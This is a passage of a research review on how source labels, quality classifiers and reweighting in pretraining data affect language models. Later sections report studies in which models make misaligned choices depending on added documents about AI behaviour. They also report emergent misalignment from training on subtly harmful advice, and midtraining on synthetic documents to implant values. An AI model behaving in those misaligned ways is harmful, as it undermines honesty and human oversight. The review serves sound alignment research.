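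The main comparison used models with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The team averaged scores across ten benchmarks. The prompts included five worked examples before each question and no source label.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens | 55.7 |
| Ordinary, 160 billion tokens after stricter filtering | 56.0 |
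| Ordinary, 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Labels for 90%, then a cooldown | 56.7 |
| Labels on 90% of documents throughout | 56.4 |
| Labels on every document, no cooldown | 50.3 |

The one-point gain matters because ordinary training needed 50 per cent more data to achieve it, while the labels added almost nothing to the cost of training. The team had the budget for only one run of each kind. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last tenth of the ordinary run on three different sets of documents, and the average score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. That probably understates the noise, since the three runs shared their first 90 per cent. Even so, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, because labels also helped with two other corpora, by 0.8 and 1.1 points, and with models of other sizes. Larger models of 3 and 8 billion parameters gained 0.6 points each, and a model of 600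 million gained only 0.2.

The labelled model was no better at predicting text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 13.3 on unseen documents, against 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the model trained on more data. The gains were also uneven. It improved by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science but lost 1.0 on common-sense questions and 1.6 on questions about social situations.

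Of the ten benchmarks, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring trust in sources, because its questions cover common misconceptions. Labels raised the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score on all three corpora, including from 35.2 to 38.5 in the main comparison. But they lowered the score at the other three model sizes, only slightly for the largest. Weaker models also seem to do better on this benchmark. The ordinary model scored 39.1 after a tenth of its training and 35.2 at the end, and the model with no cooldown, which was the worst overall, scored 41.0. These results give little reason to think that labels made the models less likely to repeat popular errors.

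Leaving out the cooldown hurt some tasks far more than others. The score on common-sense questions fell from 64.8 to 37.2, while a test of everyday physical reasoning lost only 1.4 points. A cooldown of 16 billion tokens was enough to lift the average above the ordinary model's, so the model probably already had the knowledge but could not use it properly without a label. Doubling the cooldown left the average almost unchanged at 56.8, and tripling it reduced the average to 56.2.

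### Random strings in place of names

Gao and colleagues then tried to find out what about the label helped. In the most informative test, they replaced each domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" and used the same string for every page from that site.

| Label during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Domain name | 56.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 |
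| Topic written by another language model | 56.6 |
| Domain name for the most common 0.2% of sites, "unknown" for the rest | 56.4 |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |

The random strings worked as well as the real names. A model could learn Wikipedia's reputation from the many texts about it in a web corpus, but the corpus contains none about 7dsjuj3a-olp0. If the benefit had depended on a site's reputation, replacing the names with random strings should have reduced it.

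Even with this control, the model could have learned a site's track record from the site's own pages. The same string precedes all of them, so the model could notice that pages with that string tend to agree with other evidence, as the fine-tuned models did with their random tags. The topic labels make this explanation less likely, because a topic such as "gaming forum" covers both careful and careless sites, yet topics helped almost as much as names. The results for smaller sites also make it less likely. Naming only the most common 0.2 per cent of sites, each with more than about 1,000 pages, lost about a third of the gain, so naming the smaller sites helped too, even though a few dozen pages provide little evidence of a site's accuracy. The labels seem to help by grouping similar documents together.

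Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses about why grouping helps, but did not test them against each other. The model may identify which groups contain useful material and learn more from them, or it may organise what it learns better without distinguishing the groups by quality. Even if the first is right, the model would be identifying material that is useful for prediction, and Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk biographies showed that this is separate from truth. The sites with the most pages in DCLM include Wikipedia, the *Guardian*, Urban Dictionary and FanFiction.net, and grouping each site's pages helps a model predict both news and fan fiction.

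### A second team gets different results

Fan and colleagues ran a similar comparison in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. They mixed labelled and unlabelled documents throughout training and tried three kinds of label. The first was the full web address. The second was a classifier's score for the page's educational value, from 0 to 5, though only three values appeared because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that score 3 or more. The third combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as a personal blog or a knowledge article. They tested each model on nine benchmarks without labels, both with and without worked examples in the prompt.

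| Label during training | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Gao and colleagues' method | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Only the web address helped, and only when the prompt contained examples. With five examples, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the score that the ordinary model reached after 100 billion. The quality score, the only label here that tries to grade a document, did not improve the model's accuracy, and adding it to the address removed the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that the two labels gave conflicting signals, because the groups that the model inferred from addresses did not match the groups defined by the scores.

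Gao and colleagues' method brought no improvement. Fan and colleagues list the different corpus, model and testing software as possible reasons. The peak learning rate was also ten times higher in the Princeton runs. The failure probably came more from the recipe than from the idea, since addresses did help when the Swiss team mixed in unlabelled documents from the start. But the Princeton team had compared the same two recipes, and the cooldown scored slightly higher, at 56.7 against 56.4. The differences are small and mostly come from single runs, so neither team has shown which recipe is better.

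### Finer labels and labels at the end

Fan and colleagues followed up with *Beyond URLs* (ICLR 2026). They suspected that their earlier quality and topic labels had failed because they were too coarse. They replaced the three-level quality score with the classifier's unrounded estimate, written as a number from 25 to 50, and had a language model write a free-text description of each document's topic and format. They also tried putting each label after the document, so that the model being trained had to predict it.

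| Label | Before the document | After the document |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, 25 to 50 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |
| Five blank tokens, the same for every document | 47.1 | not tested |

The ordinary model scored 46.7, and every score above that is an average of three runs. When the labels came before the document, finer ones beat coarse ones in both cases. This fits the grouping explanation, because three quality levels divide a corpus into three very large groups, while a two-digit score divides it into about 26 smaller ones. The quality score can therefore help, but the benefit may have little to do with measuring quality.

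The blank tokens are a useful control because they contain no information about the document. They still raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 1.0 for the web address, so part of the benefit may not depend on information about the source. The markers that enclose a label had no effect when left empty. Fan and colleagues found that the model's attention to each blank token differed between good and poor documents. The model had apparently learned to use the tokens to help sort documents by quality, although nobody had graded them.

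The team also divided the web address into parts. Training with the site's name alone gave a score of 47.2, compared with 46.9 for the rest of the address and 47.7 for the full address, so both parts contributed. The opening "https://" attracted much of the model's attention but gave no benefit. Combining the address with the fine quality score sped up early learning, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training.

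Placing a quality score after the document resembles source criticism more than placing it in front, because the model has to judge the text from its content. The three-level score helped in this position, but the two-digit score hardly did, even though the model learned to predict it very accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that the harder task dominated training, and probes of the model's internal activity support this, since the model that predicted two-digit scores represented quality slightly better and topic worse. The scores come from a classifier trained on another model's ratings of how educational a page is, so the language model learns to imitate those ratings.

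More probes tested whether training with labels changes the information a model extracts from unlabelled text. They tested for a document's quality, topic and author, using 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers for authorship. The ordinary model had the lowest accuracy on all three, and models trained with web addresses were among the best at distinguishing writers and levels of quality. Labels therefore seem to make a model more sensitive to signs of where a text came from, which it would need to weigh sources. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and a model can detect that a page is poor and still treat its claims as true.

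### Why short prompts can suffer

Fan and colleagues' models benefited from web addresses only when the prompt contained worked examples. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) had already found a stronger version of this pattern in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages instead of web text.

A string in these languages begins as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two or three others, and further rules replace each of those in turn, through five levels. At each level, the generating program chooses at random between two sets of rules, which gives 32 possible grammars. The label records some or all of these choices. It is an idealised source label because it determines exactly which kind of text will follow. Half the training strings carried the label, and the other half had blanks in its place. The team then gave the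 model the first few symbols of a new string, with blanks for the label, and measured how often it completed the string without breaking the rules.

| Choices in the training label | 5 symbols given | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 of 5 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 of 5 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given only five symbols, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. Given 25 or more, most of the models trained with labels did slightly better than the model trained without them. The team also used probes to test whether the models' internal activity revealed the grammar. After five symbols, the probes did no better than guessing for models trained on three or five choices, but by 50 to 100 symbols those models had largely caught up.

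Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the same kind of average as in the encyclopedia and forum calculation, here for a prompt $x$, a continuation $y$ and the possible labels $m$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_m P(m \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, m)$$

Labels make it easier for a model to learn the last factor, which is what each kind of source writes. But a model that is given the label doesn't have to infer the source from the text, so it gets less practice at the first factor. This matters only when the prompt is short, because a long prompt contains enough clues about the source to make up for it.

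One measurement doesn't fit this explanation well. Five symbols into a string, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well, with losses between 0.8866 and 0.8867. A model that couldn't tell which grammar had generated the string should have done worse. Higuchi and colleagues report the result but don't resolve the discrepancy.

On the web, the damage has been much milder. Fan and colleagues' address-trained model was slightly better than the ordinary one even without examples, though their quality labels lowered performance by 0.9 points. A model has to learn from the text of a page even when it sees the address, because the address doesn't determine the page's content the way the grammar labels determine a grammar. The weakness could still matter for trust, because a question such as "Did Marbot cross the Danube in May 1809?" contains few clues about whether to rely on a memoir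 or an army's records, and a model trained on labels may be worse at choosing between them.

### Addresses as instructions

A user can also supply the label. Gao and colleagues made up a web address to suit each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster.com" for the science questions, without trying several and keeping the best. Adding the addresses raised the average score of the model trained with labels from 56.7 to 57.2, and that of the model trained without them from 55.7 to 55.8. The made-up sites had no record of accuracy, so the model must have been responding to the words in their names.

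In the team's comparison, the model scored 54.7 on the common-sense questions with no address, 60.9 with the address of a real trivia site, and 53.6 with that of a notorious message board. The trivia site, whose name suggests a quiz, accounts for 6.2 of the 7.3 points between the two sites. If the model strongly distrusted the message board, that address should have lowered its score by more than 1.1 points.

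For the toxicity test, the team drew 4,096 short samples from each model with no prompt, and then again with Wikipedia's domain name in front. A classifier trained on nearly two million comments scored the samples for insults, obscenity and other abuse. Adding the domain name lowered both models' scores, and it lowered the labelled model's more. Since the ordinary model had never trained with labels, it must have learned the association from text that mentions Wikipedia. The team did not test either model with prompts meant to provoke abuse.

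Fan and colleagues found a way to exaggerate a label's influence. The model scores every possible next token once with the label and once without it, and the difference is multiplied by a factor $\gamma$:

$$z_\gamma = z_{\text{none}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{label}} - z_{\text{none}})$$

At $\gamma = 0$ the label has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and above 1 it has a stronger effect. GPT-4o's average mark for the model's continuations of health prompts rose from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10 with a label for health articles and $\gamma$ set to 1.5. The marks covered coherence and relevance as well as correctness.

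The same method also produced confident falsehoods. Given a label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, with $\gamma$ set to 2, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "of his taste in makeup". It also made false claims under a respectable label. Given the address of a medical news site, it wrote that Paris was known for the discovery of insulin and the X-ray, which were actually discovered in Toronto and Würzburg, respectively. In both cases the label set the topic and style, and the model made up facts to fit.

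Even an explicit grade worked unreliably. The team put "Quality Score: 5" before history prompts and amplified its influence. The model trained on such scores received 6.5 out of 10 for its continuations, while the ordinary model, trained without them, received 7.0. On health prompts, the model trained on scores did better, with 8.7 to the ordinary model's 8.1.

### Questions with two right answers

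Most of these benchmarks have one correct answer per question, so they can't show whether a model connects a claim with its source. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with questions whose answers depend on the country. For example, the school year starts in September in the United States, but not in Australia or Japan. A model may have read all the answers without learning which country each one applies to.

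In one study, researchers trained models from scratch on 41.9 billion tokens of English-language news, with and without a label giving each article's web address, country and continent. They then wrote 1,700 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differed only in the country named in the label. A model passed if changing the country shifted its preference towards the right answer for each country. Three people checked a sample of 50 pairs and accepted 46 by majority vote.

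| Model size | Label only with the question | Label in training and with the question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Without a label on the question, the two versions are identical and no model can pass. Most of the success therefore comes from naming the country in the question, though model size also matters a great deal. Training with labels added 1.7 points to the smaller model and 2.8 to the larger, which for the larger model is about 47 more pairs out of 1,700. This modest gain is the clearest evidence from pretraining that a label can help a model connect facts with the places they came from. Each model was trained only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

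The web address alone provided most of the improvement in how well the models predicted unseen news. Adding the country and continent changed little, because many addresses already reveal the country through an ending such as ".jp" or the name of a local newspaper. Mukherjee and colleagues did not try random strings, which would have shown whether the meaning of the address mattered. When they left out one continent's articles at a time, labels could not make up for the missing text.

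In these pairs, a Japanese newspaper and an American one can both be right because they describe different school systems. The model has to work out where each answer applies, which is an important part of reading a source, but it never has to decide that one newspaper is wrong. A historian has the harder problem of choosing between Marbot and the army's records, because both describe the same night on the same river.

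### Labels in a production model

The largest model in this group is *Step 3.5 Flash*, which the Chinese company StepFun trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training example began with a readable line giving the type of content (such as code, book, paper or web page), the language, the domain and the source. StepFun cites the earlier research as its reason for adding this line. The appendix on the labels shows that they are practical at this scale, but it doesn't measure how much they help because it doesn't compare the model with an unlabelled one.

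The developers handled quality separately. They used six automatic scorers to sort web pages into five tiers, then discarded the lowest two and sampled most heavily from the highest. The appendix does not list the tier as part of the label. So the model may learn that a text is a paper or a web page, but the developers' judgement of its quality affects only whether and how often the text appears in training.

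### What the labels leave out

These labels do best on two of the historians' and philosophers' seven criteria, authenticity and the purpose of the text. A crawler records the address when it downloads a page, so a domain name is good evidence of which site published it. It is much weaker evidence of who wrote the page, since every contributor to Stack Overflow, for example, gets the same label. Forged labels are a separate problem, because a model in use follows an invented address as readily as a real one. A label such as "Horror" or "personal blog" indicates a text's purpose and is a good reason not to read the text as a factual report, but none of the teams tested whether a model is less likely to treat such a text's claims as true.

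The labels barely cover the other qualities of a single source. Mukherjee and colleagues' country label has some bearing on access to the facts, because a Kenyan newspaper is better placed than a Canadian one to know when Kenyan schools open. The quality score is the closest to a measure of competence, but it rates how educational a page looks, so a clear, well-organised lesson with a wrong date could score highly. No team used a record of how many of a site's claims had proved true, the kind of evidence that Goldman considered especially promising. No label covers candour. A model might learn from a company's web address that its pages always praise its products, but the experiments don't show whether it would discount the praise.

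Domain labels also don't reveal copying. If forty newspapers print the same agency report, it appears under forty unrelated labels. On corroboration, none of the teams tested which answer a model gives after training on labelled sites that contradict each other about the same fact. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small version of such a test for fine-tuning, and a pretraining team could plant similar claims in a web corpus.

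Values received even less attention. The toxicity test measured how a model writes. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model gained 8.4 points on a benchmark of opinions around the world and 5.1 on one about social norms, but these benchmarks test whether a model can predict what people in a given country think, which it can do without sharing their views. Researchers who wanted to change a model's behavior have instead used labels that mark harmful text directly. It is also unclear whether the gains from source labels would last in a finished assistant, since Gao and colleagues did not study how their method interacts with post-training.

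## Filtering and reweighting sources

Developers can also act on a source's quality without telling the model anything about it. They drop pages that score badly, or show the model more text from sources that score well. Most large training corpora depend on one or both methods. The scores in common use mainly measure how much a text improves test results or how closely it resembles a reference text, not how reliable it is.

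### How DoReMi sets the weights

A training corpus usually combines many sources, and someone has to decide how much of each to include. The Pile, a public collection with 22 parts, set its proportions by rule of thumb. Other developers tuned theirs on benchmarks, which can take thousands of trial models. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used two small models to find the weights instead. Their method has three steps:

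1. Train a small reference model, with 280 million parameters, on the default proportions. Its loss on each source shows how predictable that text can become for a model of this size.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy. At every training step, measure its excess loss on each source, which is its own loss minus the reference model's, with negative values counted as zero. Raise the weight of sources with a high excess loss and lower the others.
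3. Average the weights over the whole run, discard both small models, and train the large model on text sampled in those proportions.

The proxy's training solves

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_i \alpha_i \left[\, \bar\ell_\theta(D_i) - \bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(D_i) \,\right]$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of source $D_i$, the weights add up to 1, and each $\bar\ell$ is an average loss per token. The weights move towards whichever source the proxy has furthest to go on, while the proxy's parameters $\theta$ move to close that gap. In each update, the algorithm multiplies a source's weight by $e$ raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescales. If two sources start with equal weights and excess losses of 0.2 and 0, their new weights are about 55 and 45 per cent.

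| Part of The Pile | Default share | DoReMi's share |
|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 11.2% | 60.6% |
| YouTube subtitles | 0.4% | 5.0% |
| Philosophy papers | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Wikipedia | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Stack Exchange | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Court opinions | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 10.7% | 0.5% |

With these weights, a model of 8 billion parameters scored 6.5 points higher than the ordinary model on average across five tests, and it reached the ordinary model's accuracy in 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. It also predicted every part of The Pile better, including the parts that had lost most of their share. Its accuracy on trivia questions based on Wikipedia rose even though it was trained on less text from Wikipedia.

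The table gives YouTube subtitles more weight than medical papers, but this doesn't mean they are more trustworthy. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few samples of text that is very easy or very hard to predict, and that text of medium difficulty helps with everything else. The weights also depend on the proxy. A proxy with 1 billion parameters moved most of the weight to a different collection of web pages. On another dataset, the method gave conversations 22 per cent and news 2 per cent, similar to the 27 and 2 per cent that other developers had reached by tuning on benchmarks.

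The excess loss is high when a small model can learn a text that the proxy hasn't learned yet. A source full of errors that follow a rule can meet that condition as easily as an accurate one. In Krestnikov's experiments with wrong arithmetic, models mostly learned a single false rule as readily as the true one.

### Quality classifiers

Weighting a whole source treats its good and bad pages the same, so developers score individual pages with a classifier, a small program trained on examples of good and ordinary text.

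The builders of DCLM, the web corpus that Gao and colleagues used, chose fastText to filter pages. It is a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the classifier scores each page by its resemblance to a set of good examples, and the builders keep the top scorers. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes how they tried various sets of good examples and compared the resulting models on benchmarks. The best set combined machine-written answers to users' requests with popular answers from a Reddit forum called "Explain Like I'm Five". The classifier was trained to distinguish these from random web pages, which served as the ordinary examples.

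A well-explained answer on Reddit may well be right, and readers sometimes vote down errors, but the classifier learns the vocabulary of such answers and cannot check a claim. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a classifier built in the same way had rated as having no chance of being high quality, and found that many were well written and informative. The classifier had apparently learned to treat the news article format as a sign of low quality, because news appeared among the random web pages and hardly ever among the good examples.

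According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), FineWeb-Edu was built by having Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. A much smaller model, trained to reproduce those scores, then rated all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, of which 1.3 trillion passed. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reprints the scoring instructions with an added line about language. A page earns points for basic information on educational topics, for suitability to school curricula and for being "outstanding in its educational value". The instructions include no criteria for whether the page is accurate, who wrote it or how the author knew the information.

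In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much of the score depends on presentation. They asked a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the averages from two similar classifiers rose by more. With a cut-off of 3, between 5 and 7 per cent of the pages failed in their original form but passed once rewritten. These figures are approximate because the model may have changed some of the content.

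Three people also scored each of 100 pages by the same instructions. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's, so part of the problem lies in the ratings the classifier learned from. The pages were those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

Historians know that forgers copy the official formulas at the top of a charter because these make it look genuine. An encyclopedic tone is likewise poor evidence that a page is accurate, because writers of inaccurate pages can imitate it.

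### Current practice

Since 2025, developers have combined weights for sources with scores for pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes first choosing the proportions of sources and topics, then repeating the best pages within each topic. The training data included several copies of each page in the top 5 per cent for quality and one copy of every other page the developers kept. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) repeated a small set of pages that DCLM's classifier had ranked highest, and found that the best number of repeats grows with the training budget.

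The mixture can also change during training. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a French and English model trained at first on 70 to 80 per cent web text. The developers gradually replaced this text with sources they considered better, and used the most selective mixture only for the last 100 billion tokens.

Many more methods for finding the proportions in which to mix sources have appeared since DoReMi. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) groups them into formulas that predict the loss of a mixture, small proxy models, and regressions fitted to many trial runs. *Olmix* evaluated its method by scores on downstream tasks, which improved by 11.6 per cent over training without any mixing. Quality scores for individual pages have also become more detailed. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) rated German pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality, but not for accuracy.

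| Method | What it rewards | How an unreliable source can do well |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Text that a small model can learn but has not yet learned | Its errors follow a pattern |
| DCLM's classifier | Resemblance to assistant answers and popular Reddit explanations | It explains a mistake clearly |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Resemblance to pages that a language model rated as educational | It reads like a school lesson |
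| *Olmix* | Scores on benchmark tasks | It is wrong where no benchmark looks |

Benchmarks come closest to testing reliability, because many of their questions have correct answers and a model trained on a mixture full of false answers would score lower. But the result is one weight for a whole group of documents, so reliable and unreliable documents in the same group are weighted equally.

### One witness counted three times

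Repeating a good page has a cost that historians would notice. In training, a document with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda$ times its usual loss, and

$$\lambda \log P(x) = \log P(x)^{\lambda}$$

Tripling a document's weight is the same as cubing the probability that the model gives it. Three independent documents with the same content would also have that effect.

In the earlier arithmetic, a witness with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised the probability of a claim from 0.1 to 0.47. Three independent witnesses of that quality would raise it to 0.98, but three copies of one article of that quality would still raise it only to 0.47. A reader who trusts the article more should give it a higher likelihood ratio, perhaps 20, which would raise the probability to 0.69. The right ratio depends on how often the source is wrong, not on how many copies of it are in a dataset.

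Language models do not follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the error also appears in simple frequencies. If one encyclopedia article affirms a claim and three people on a forum independently deny it, training pushes the model towards giving the claim a probability of 25 per cent. Showing the model the article three times raises this to 50 per cent without adding any evidence.

Repeating text is still useful because it helps models remember facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, models stored far less when each fact appeared 100 times among junk than when it appeared 300 times. But repeating an article also makes a model believe it more, which a developer may not want.

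Developers also remove copies. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz list deleting near-duplicate pages among the standard steps in preparing a corpus. This removes word-for-word reprints of an agency report in different newspapers, but it would miss a writer like Ségur if he retold Pelet's story in his own words. A pipeline can also delete nine of ten reprints of a report and later add several copies of the remaining one because it scored well.

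### What a model reads about AI systems

Filtering and reweighting also affect how a model behaves, though researchers who develop mixing methods rarely measure this. Li and colleagues, who doubled the weight on mathematics, say that reweighting could change how much bias and harmful content a model picks up, but they did not evaluate this. Tice and colleagues did measure a change in behavior in their study of how training text about AI systems influences a model's choices.

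The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. The filter deleted any page that contained certain names, such as HAL 9000 or OpenAI, and any page that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". It removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining documents, which the researchers replaced by repeating other pages. They designed the filter to miss as little as possible, so it also deleted harmless text, including a news report about a public meeting on military ethics.

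For other models, the team kept all the web text and added its machine-written documents about AI systems behaving well or badly. The team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of 2,671 test scenarios, and none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook.

| Training text | Matched scenarios, before post-training | Textbook scenarios, before post-training | Matched scenarios, after post-training |
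|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| AI discussion filtered out, good behaviour added throughout | 4% | 4% | 7% |

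The figures are rates of misaligned choices. For the last column, the team told each model to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

Filtering helped, but adding examples of good behaviour helped much more. Doing both was only slightly better than adding the examples alone. The examples also improved answers to the textbook scenarios, so the models had learned more than the right answers to particular questions. On seven tests of general ability, the models trained with the added examples and no filtering scored 2 to 4 points lower on average than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

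They also tested whether later training would undo the gains, by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, none of it about safety. The models made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates as at the end of post-training. Some researchers expect a model to revert towards its pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs it. The team had reported this effect in an earlier draft, based on a smaller test, but dropped the claim when the larger test didn't reproduce it.

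The form of the documents may matter too. In a side experiment, the team added classic novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These worked much less well than the documents written for the scenarios. But the novels also contained less about AI per page and had little to do with the high-stakes choices in the test, so the result doesn't establish that models discount fiction.

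### Midtraining for animal welfare

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried a similar method on a value that developers seldom train for. They trained Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 2,500 machine-written reports and policy papers. The documents claimed that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. A program filled in the details from lists of 50 institutions and 40 subject areas. For comparison, they trained a second model on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

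The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, city planning and invented species. Another language model graded each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considered animals' interests and whether it avoided false certainty.

| Unrelated examples in later training | Model trained on documents | Model trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 40% |
| 2,500 | 48% | 42% |
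| 5,000 | 52% | 52% |

The initial 37-point gap exaggerates the advantage of documents. The document-trained model learned from 5.1 million tokens about compassion, and the other model from 0.2 million. Most of the document-trained model's lead disappeared after 2,500 examples of ordinary instructions. By 5,000 examples the two models were level, partly because the other model had improved.

A better control used documents about urban density, which the team produced in the same way. The model trained on animal documents scored 56 per cent and the one trained on urban density documents scored 45. This 11-point difference is a fairer estimate of how much the subject matter contributed. The animal documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom they never mentioned, and this effect remained after further training.

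Brazilek and Tidmarsh report, without figures, that appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. Slocum and colleagues found no such effect when they measured belief in implanted facts. Both could be right if citing a famous institution helps teach a model values more than facts, but Slocum and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they measured the effect. The institutions' names came from a list, so they gave a reader no reason to believe the claims.

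The grader is another weak point. Nobody had compared its marks with those of human experts, and the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also wrote the documents. The score was 47 per cent with Gemini's documents and 37 and 38 per cent with documents by two other models. Gemini may have written better documents, or it may have given higher marks to answers that resembled its own writing.

The effect faded in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment but lasted in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training explains the difference, because they started from a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from scratch. Tice and colleagues also added about 5 billion tokens during pretraining, roughly a thousand times as many as Brazilek and Tidmarsh used.

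### Tracing traits to documents

If training text gives a model its dispositions, researchers want to know when this happens and which documents are responsible. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* addresses the timing. The researchers had 17 saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, from different points in its pretraining, continue stories about a character called Alex, who was cruel in some and harmless in others. They used the average difference in the model's internal activity between the cruel and harmless stories as a direction for cruelty. Adding that direction to the model's activity later should make its answers crueller. They did the same for flattery, rudeness and humour.

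Usable directions appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. The cruelty direction reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction was still weak at the end. The early directions differed from the final ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3) but still worked on the finished assistant. A filter that starts late in training would therefore come after the model has learned to portray a cruel character. Tice and colleagues found that text added late can still change behaviour a great deal. The two results could both be true if a model learns many characters early and later text influences which of them it associates with an AI assistant.

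In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the documents behind emergent misalignment, a failure in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of general questions. The team compared these models with others trained on good advice in the same fields, looking for features (small components of a model's internal activity) that had grown stronger. Boosting a single feature in one well-behaved model produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time.

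They then ran a million web pages through the models and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated 23 such features. Many of the top pages were blogs, political opinion pieces and fan sites describing fictional villains. Others were accounts of abuse or domination. Features for sarcasm activated on pages about almost any subject. Filtering out the cause therefore looks difficult, since sarcasm can't be removed by blocking particular sites and villains are common in literature.

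Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the top pages after a program had tidied them into questions and answers. These human-written texts caused hardly any misalignment. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers almost a third of the time. When the same model was trained instead on new questions and answers that a language model had written from those pages, the rate was 10.4 per cent, with far fewer incoherent answers. The same procedure with random pages gave 4.0 per cent. So the subject matter contributed to the misalignment, but so did the form or the machine-written phrasing.

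The ranking shows which pages activate a feature, which is weaker than showing which pages created it. The four models' training data is secret, so the team used an open web corpus instead. A direct test would remove the pages that activate the feature from pretraining and measure the result, but this was beyond the team's budget.

### The case for keeping bad text

The argument for removing abusive text from training data is that a model can't imitate what it has never read. But a model that has never read abuse may be worse at recognising it and harder to correct. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this second argument.

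They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, such as steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from prompts about minority groups.

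| Correction | Toxicity without 4chan text | Toxicity with 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

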